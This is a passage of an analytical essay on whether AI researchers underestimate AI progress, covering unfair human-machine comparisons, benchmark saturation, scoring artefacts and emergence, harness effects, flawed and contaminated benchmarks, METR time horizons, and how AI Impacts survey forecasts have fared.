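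Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She gives it two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asks it to reply with the number of the better one. If it gives the wrong number, it may not have learned the grammar, or it may have learned the grammar but have trouble comparing two sentences and reporting its choice as a number.

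A language model may fail a question about grammar even though it is sensitive to the rule. A researcher can check by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences, one with the correct "has" and one with "have". If the sentence with "has" gets the higher probability, the model is sensitive to agreement in this case and failed the question for another reason. Hu and Frank (2024) compared the two methods on models of several sizes and found that measuring probabilities directly often gave better results than asking the model. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing.

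Professionals make this mistake too. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) reported that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Other cases are harder to settle. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, for instance, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet runs G, T, K, B, R, W, D, H and GTK becomes GTR, then BRW should become BRH. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability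 to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models of the time did badly without a tool. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. This explanation is plausible, and giving the model a tool that counts would test it. If the gap closes, counting was the obstacle; otherwise, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

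Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers are so anxious not to overestimate machines that they are quick to attribute a failure to a missing ability. That would be a bias among the people whose forecasts are at issue. But their evidence is a handful of published disputes. These show that researchers sometimes make unfair comparisons, but not how often, or whether those who do also forecast later dates.

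### The AI effect

Once a machine can do something, people often stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a tendency computer scientists call the AI effect. Suppose someone lists ten tasks that require intelligence, and ten years later machines can do four of them. Progress is then four out of ten. But if the person removes each task from the list once a machine can do it, the score is zero out of six, and it will stay at zero until the list is empty.

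Buckner is wary of critics who ask for "real" or "genuine" intelligence, since they can raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Bringsjord and colleagues (2018), for example, denied that deep neural networks really learn, arguing that a real learner must be able to demonstrate what it has learned from formal definitions. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

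It can also be reasonable to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence. Playing chess at the highest level once seemed to require general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, yet it would have needed completely new programming to play any other game. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a program could excel at chess without it. Their change of mind would be suspect only if Deep Blue had also shown the wider abilities they had expected to go with chess skill.

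### The same work under different labels

Labelling experiments measure prejudice more directly, because the work stays the same and only the information about its author changes. In Zhang and Gosline's *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), ChatGPT-4 and ten professionals from a leading consulting firm wrote advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns. In other versions, a professional reworked ChatGPT's text or ChatGPT reworked a professional's. Then 1,203 members of an online panel rated the results from 1 to 7. Some knew how each text was produced, while others saw no mention of AI.

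Without labels, ChatGPT's texts received an average rating of 5.29 and the professionals' texts 4.93. Knowing that a professional had written a text raised its rating by 0.09 points and the price participants would pay by about 20%. Knowing that it was ChatGPT's lowered the rating by 0.05 points, which could easily be chance.

Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans rather than dislike AI. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the estimated penalty for ChatGPT is so imprecise that the true one could be larger than the bonus for humans. In any case, the labels made too little difference to put the professionals ahead.

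In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues found a larger effect in three experiments on rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell human from AI text in a blind test, but they favored text labeled "Human Generated" over text labeled "AI Generated" by a preference score of over 30%.

Neither study was designed to test AI researchers, and neither collected forecasts. People can also prefer human work without being mistaken about machines. Many people would pay more for a painting than for a perfect copy of it without thinking the copyist lacks skill.

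### When an unhuman method really does fail

Some suspicion of machines that succeed in unhuman ways is justified. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the shuffled-alphabet study, argued that four fallacies lead people to expect too much of AI. People assume that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence, and that what is easy for humans will be easy for machines. They name programs and benchmarks after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then take the names literally. They also assume that intelligence resides entirely in the brain, so a machine doesn't need a body.

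Her point about names is especially strong. A high score on a test called "reading comprehension" shows that a system can pass that test, but not that it can do everything the name suggests. The claim about bodies is more speculative, and it helps forecasters only if they can use it to identify tasks that a system without a body will fail.

Networks also learn shortcuts, which Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Zech and colleagues (2018) found an example in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, which improved their scores because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. On X-rays from outside hospitals, they did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. A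 doctor would have been right to distrust these networks because they didn't work the way a human does.

Firestone describes a machine failure that remains even when the comparison with people is fair. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned to tell whether shapes were touching, but on sameness they did little or no better than chance. On one sameness problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably better than chance after a million. The comparison is fair because poor eyesight can't explain people's success, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked the ability, but he doesn't extend that conclusion to every possible design.

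Researchers do not always compare machines with an idealised human. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, complains that the human side is often too weak. In a study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions to be good or very good, compared with 22% of physicians' answers. But the physicians had been replying to strangers on the discussion site Reddit, where few people do their best work. Such a comparison makes AI look further ahead than it is.

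### Telling prejudice from a sound objection

Critics who object to the way a machine succeeds should be able to predict where it will fail. If they think it has only memorised its answers, or doesn't really understand them, they should name new inputs on which it will do badly and people will do well, before anyone runs the test. The testers then give the machine and the people equivalent instructions, examples and tools. If the machine still fails where the critics predicted, their objection was sound. If it succeeds and they repeat the objection without predicting another failure, they are no longer talking about what the machine can do.

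Defenders of the machine have to accept a matching rule, or they could explain away any failure. If they blame an unrelated obstacle, they must name it and show that the machine succeeds without it. Lampinen did this for nested sentences. But a change of hospital is not an unrelated obstacle for the X-ray networks, because a doctor needs a tool that recognises pneumonia wherever the X-ray was taken.

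A valid criticism of today's systems may be a poor guide to next year's, so a forecaster also has to ask what it would take to fix the failure. Training on different pictures cured the preference for texture that had led an image network to mistake a cat for an elephant. But a million examples didn't teach the networks to recognise when two things were the same, which suggested that they needed a new design. A researcher at the time could reasonably have predicted slower progress because of the second failure, but hardly because of the first.

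## What familiar benchmarks fail to show

Even researchers who judge AI systems fairly usually rely on benchmark scores. These scores can stay flat for several unrelated reasons while the systems improve. Researchers who mistake flat scores for stalled systems will forecast too little progress.

### Scores near the ceiling

A system can gain 20 points on a benchmark by improving from 60% to 80%, but once it scores 98%, it can gain only two more, however capable it becomes. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer shows improvement.

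Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 benchmarks for language models. They took the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and divided it by the gap's standard error (SE), roughly the difference that chance alone would produce:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top five systems' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are far apart. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Even among the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated.

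These figures depend heavily on how the index counts a benchmark's questions. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions counts as 20. If the best system scores 95% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is 0.86, but it would be 0.05 if all 400 questions counted. When the researchers tried full counts, more than four in five benchmarks moved to a different saturation category, although their order stayed much the same.

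The index also measures only how close together the top scores are. It is high even when five systems all score about 30%, a pattern that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Stagnation may mean that the systems are stuck, whereas a ceiling means that the test has no questions left that they can't answer. Even real stagnation can end abruptly when a new kind of model arrives, as it did on some earlier benchmarks.

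The usual remedy is a harder test, but that can hide progress at the low end of the scale. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%. On this test, a system could improve from failing school algebra to almost solving the easiest conjecture, and its score would stay at zero.

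### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tasks count as done only if every step is right. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. For 20 steps, that gives the following success rates.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
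| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI system must get all 20 steps of a task right, improving its reliability on each step from 50% to 80% is a big gain, but its success rate on the whole task only rises from almost 0% to about 1%. Going from 90% to 99% per step raises the success rate from 12% to 82%. A forecaster who saw only the success rate would think that AI had stalled and then leapt ahead. These figures are rough, since systems sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes.

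This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. Wei and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that small language models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their criterion is that models perform no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many such leaps come from the scoring. When they replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous measures, performance mostly improved smoothly.

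*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the argument in general form. Suppose a model's underlying ability *z* grows smoothly with its size *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If the benchmark gives 1 when *z* exceeds a pass mark and 0 otherwise, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at some size, even though the ability does not change unusually at that size.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every leap. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using both accuracy and the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Both measures started to improve only once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition many times from different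 random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into separate clusters, so chance may partly decide whether a given model learns a skill.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for leaps. The statistic divides the total gain by the median gain from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though the final jump is 70 points.

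The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) presents evidence of real leaps, but it also acknowledges that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some could be real. If pass-or-fail scoring produced a leap, a forecaster could have predicted it by checking how many steps the systems got right, but giving partial credit in this way would have given no warning of a real leap. Pass-or-fail scores are still the better guide to whether a system is useful, because one false step invalidates a proof, but they are a poor guide to how close a system is to becoming useful.

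### One model, two scores

A system can also fail because of how people test it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. An AI system plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

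ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning from move to move and condensed the record when it became long. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

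OpenAI had complained about this kind of problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted a model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, since the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that the harness matters a great deal.

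ARC Prize still treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, because the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, while the other harness relies on features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize also thinks that a truly general AI should decide for itself what to write down. Those are good reasons to use the lower score when comparing models, but the higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do with the memory features its maker provides.

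Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% from one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from another. In the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Before the launch, the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, thought that AI systems might need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. But in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

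### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A system reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the system can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and others accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't give that name, so correct repairs failed unless the system happened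 to choose it.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A system that repaired every fault correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to the ceiling. A researcher at Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions were holding scores near 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. These findings may be compatible, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, apparently with help from answers it had seen in training.

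OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The flaws in SWE-bench Pro therefore raise scores as well as lower them, so readers cannot infer a system's true ability from its total score.

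FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had a similar flaw. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. Not all of these errors made a problem useless. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

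Suppose a third of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A system that can solve 6% of the problems will score about 4%, and one that can solve 90% will score about 60%. An improvement of 84 points then looks like one of 56, and even a perfect system would score only about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of the systems much the same. FrontierMath was therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for judging how much mathematics AI could do.

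### Abilities that few people measure

Some abilities improve without a well-known benchmark to record them, such as how much a model can work out without writing down its intermediate reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). A group that measures this ability predicted, from data up to April 2026, that the 50% time horizon without CoT could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* now puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra is close to saturating this test too. Researchers who watched only the popular benchmarks would have missed the change, and even the group that measured the ability underestimated how quickly it would improve.

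Results from outside the main leaderboards are also easy to overlook. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the project's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The developers reported the higher figure themselves, and the two scores may come from different games, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, a model weaker than Astra could already play these games almost perfectly.

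Even METR's widely read chart has gaps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, says that METR may measure a new model late or not at all. Outsiders also can't test models that a company keeps internal. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic included scores for three internal models more capable than any the public had used. Mowshowitz concedes that with the public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single step at Claude Mythos. An outsider who read every available score correctly could therefore have missed the acceleration.

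### Tasks too short for the systems

METR estimates a system's 50% time horizon from a fitted curve, which works well if the test includes many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data, and the crossing point depends on assumptions about the curve's shape. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using in spring 2026. With those tasks, systems with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might have been hard to tell apart.

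METR (2026) found that its results depended more and more on choices in the analysis as it ran out of tasks hard enough for newer systems. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model reduced the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but changed those of earlier systems less. The mistake had made progress look faster than it was, so a test at its limit can overstate progress as well as understate it.

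METR also estimated each task's length only from the people who completed it, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting the failed attempts would raise AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. With a doubling time of four months, that is only about two months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the rate of growth. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

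In November 2026, METR released results from a new task set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The systems did badly on some of the open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begin their title with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and end it with a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How benchmarks exaggerate progress

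Familiar tests can also make AI look better than it is. The questions and answers may have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. To check SWE-bench Verified for this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short piece of the description.

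Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit from keeping questions secret. Secrecy can also be incomplete. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, though that isn't evidence that OpenAI trained its models on the problems.

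Developers can raise a score by working towards a popular test, even if the test hasn't leaked. The researcher at Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to push the score up. This work may make models really better at repairing Python programs. But if developers concentrate on the skills that benchmarks cover, average benchmark scores will rise faster than general ability.

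Benchmark tasks are usually tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research problems, gives quick feedback and rarely requires a system to handle several things at once, but research on a large codebase is seldom this simple. Naam regards this as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, and argues that the gap between benchmark results and work inside AI companies is widening.

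Results from METR's new tasks support part of that criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extended the trend in coding to all of research would have overestimated how well the systems did on these tasks.

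### Flawed tests and careless readers

A benchmark can mislead even a careful reader if it has a ceiling, a pass mark, a wrong answer key or too few long tasks, or if the tester chooses a poor harness. A forecast that is too low for one of these reasons needn't involve a cognitive bias. But the reader is at fault for ignoring a known flaw, treating one failed attempt as proof of inability, or assuming that an old model's weaknesses still apply to new ones.

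There is direct evidence that AI researchers have made the last of these errors. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) criticised colleagues in language processing for understating what their best systems could do, often as a reaction to hype. One of his examples is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang altered a reading test in ways that fooled machines but not people. The best system they examined scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 and 77, but an award-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 results as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

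Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. Five examined only BERT, a 2018 model, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Some tests consist of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will do badly too, whatever their general ability. Bowman found papers that mistakenly cited such scores as measures of what language models could do.

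Researchers can have good reasons to study an old model, such as building on earlier findings about it. Bowman chose most of his cases to illustrate an argument, so they show that the error occurs among specialists but not how common it is.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Among the papers they could compare, the median one tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on.

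The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months, though authors who report dates may be more careful in other ways too. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they didn't repeat any tests with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. Many of the authors presumably specialise in medicine or law rather than AI, so the audit is better evidence about the literature AI researchers might read than about the researchers themselves.

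The gap between the best models and the models in these papers appears to be widening by about 4 points a year. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, the models in these papers improve by only about 10. Someone who relied on the papers would therefore underestimate the pace of progress as well as the current level, whereas a constant lag of nine months would just make their forecast about nine months late.

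## Surveys of AI researchers and how their forecasts turned out

Much of the evidence so far comes from members of the public, but AI Impacts has also surveyed AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It contacts everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading venues, which were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences for the first two surveys and six venues for the later ones.

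One question asks when HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) will be feasible. Another asks about full automation of labour (machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation). Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both involve judgement calls, so the dates are less exact than they look.

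| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys only in September 2026. The figures given here for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

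Most invitees did not respond, and those who did may differ from the rest. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond in 2023, and they expect HLMI earlier than others do. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its invitees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that optimists may be more likely to enter the field, which would bias the surveys in the opposite direction.

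### What a moving forecast proves

Between 2016 and 2024, the 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years closer. The shift suggests that researchers came to see their earlier forecasts as too late, but HLMI hasn't arrived, so none of the forecasts can be checked yet. If 2042 is about right, the earlier date of 2060 was much too late. But researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT, and 2060 may have been the better estimate.

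Bias would show up as predictable changes in a forecast, since even unbiased forecasters change their minds when they learn something. Forecasters who know they will name an earlier date next year should name it now. The HLMI date has moved earlier all three times, but this is weak evidence of bias, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four and the first move was only one year.

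A forecast date can also move later just because time passes without HLMI. Suppose someone thinks that HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, and a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years. If a year passes without HLMI and nothing else changes, the 50% date is still 30 years away, so it has moved a year later. It moves earlier only if news of AI progress more than offsets that delay. The drop from 2060 to 2047 therefore shows that researchers learned something in 2023 that greatly surprised them. But one surprise, however large, can't establish that they are habitually surprised by how fast AI progresses.

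The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the next 14 months. The 48-year shift sounds dramatic mainly because the date was so remote. The expected wait fell by about a third, from 142 years to 93, and the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also fell by about a third.

The surveys also reached mostly different people each time, and only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a separate 2019 survey in which 524 of 2,652 invited researchers took part. Some of the 2016 respondents answered the HLMI question again, and the year by which that group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance, but there is no sign here that researchers were steadily correcting an earlier pessimism about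 the pace of progress before ChatGPT appeared.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, so he compared the results with the researchers' forecasts of what would be feasible after five and a half years. He counted ten tasks as achieved and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

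The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Levermore then recalculated the score with every predicted wait made longer or shorter. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 gave 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 gave 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 and 0.24. If the researchers had generally predicted dates that were too late, moving the dates earlier would have improved the score, but it made the score worse.

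A score of 0.21 is mediocre. Someone who had answered 31% to every question would have scored about the same, because ten of the 32 tasks (31%) had been achieved, though nobody in 2016 knew what that share would be. Levermore scored the researchers harshly by rounding their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted their forecast as 10% at five and a half years.

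The score also depends on his judgment of which tasks had been achieved, and he was only 90% confident that the number was between 7 and 15. Changing one verdict from "not achieved" to "achieved", on a task the researchers had rated 10% likely, would worsen their score by 0.025. Two such changes would make it worse than the score from always answering 50%.

To test whether the researchers knew which tasks would be achieved first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31. That is worse than the average over all possible shuffles of his data, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts, so there is only weak evidence that the researchers could rank the tasks.

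The researchers underestimated progress in language and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics. AI had done six tasks that they gave only a 10% chance, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. But it had failed at four of the seven tasks they thought about as likely as not: StarCraft, *Angry Birds*, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Exponential growth bias would explain only the underestimates. Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, may explain some of the overestimates, such as folding laundry.

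Forecasts that are accurate over five years may still be inaccurate over thirty. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2051. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, higher than any human contestant's. The company reported this result itself, but if it is correct, the 50% date was about 25 years too late. A larger error in a longer-range forecast is consistent with exponential growth bias, although this is only one task.

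### The 2022 answers, task by task

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander also began by admiring the 2016 forecasts. He counted six that were too early and six that were too late, but his table shows seven or eight that were too early, depending on whether a difference of half a year counts. So the 2016 researchers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

He changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, which asked the same questions in the same words. The table below covers every task that he or Levermore considered achieved by 2023. The forecasts are the median years for a 50% chance of achieving each task.

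| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved, according to Alexander | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Yes |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021, or not yet | Yes |
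| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, or not yet | Yes |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Yes |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | Yes |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Yes |
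| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | No |

According to Alexander's dates, AI had already achieved three of these tasks (poker, grouping objects and Python) when researchers answered in the summer of 2022. The filmed scene would be a fourth, but he counts it as achieved when discussing the 2016 survey and as unachieved when discussing the 2022 one. He is equally inconsistent about transcription.

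People cite the Python example most often, sometimes giving the forecast year as 2027, although the median in Alexander's table is 2025. The error is real but smaller than it sounds. OpenAI's Codex could write short Python functions in 2021, but the survey described a system that gets only a specification and some examples. Codex had seen many sorting programs in training, so under a strict reading it may not have qualified. Even under that reading, 2025 is hard to defend, because the survey asked only whether a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year. Python was one of just five tasks out of 32 for which the 2022 respondents gave an earlier date than those of 2016, so they had noticed progress in coding but still underestimated it.

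The poker forecast, 2027, is a clearer mistake. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series champion, and all three of the judges who assessed the survey's tasks accepted this as meeting the description. Pluribus started every hand with a fresh stack of chips, which no tournament allows. But few respondents are likely to have had that difference in mind when they named a year, and it is probably too small to account for a forecast eight years later.

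Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so interpreted the question as asking for something harder. Alexander tests this with five tasks that were not trick questions, because ChatGPT achieved them only about three months after the survey closed. The researchers expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, so they underestimated progress on unsolved tasks too. This doesn't explain why they gave future dates for tasks AI had already done, because failing to foresee ChatGPT is a different mistake from not having heard about Pluribus. A specialist in computer vision may have missed the news about poker, as some of Meikle's participants may have.

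Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem and give the same number whenever anyone asks. In 2016, "about six years" happened to be right for some tasks, but the same answer was wrong for those tasks in 2022. The median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half the shift expected if researchers had simply repeated the same number of years. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because forecasters can reasonably push back the date of a task just because time has passed and AI hasn't done it yet. That doesn't explain the forecasts for poker, which researchers put three years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022, after a program had already done the task.

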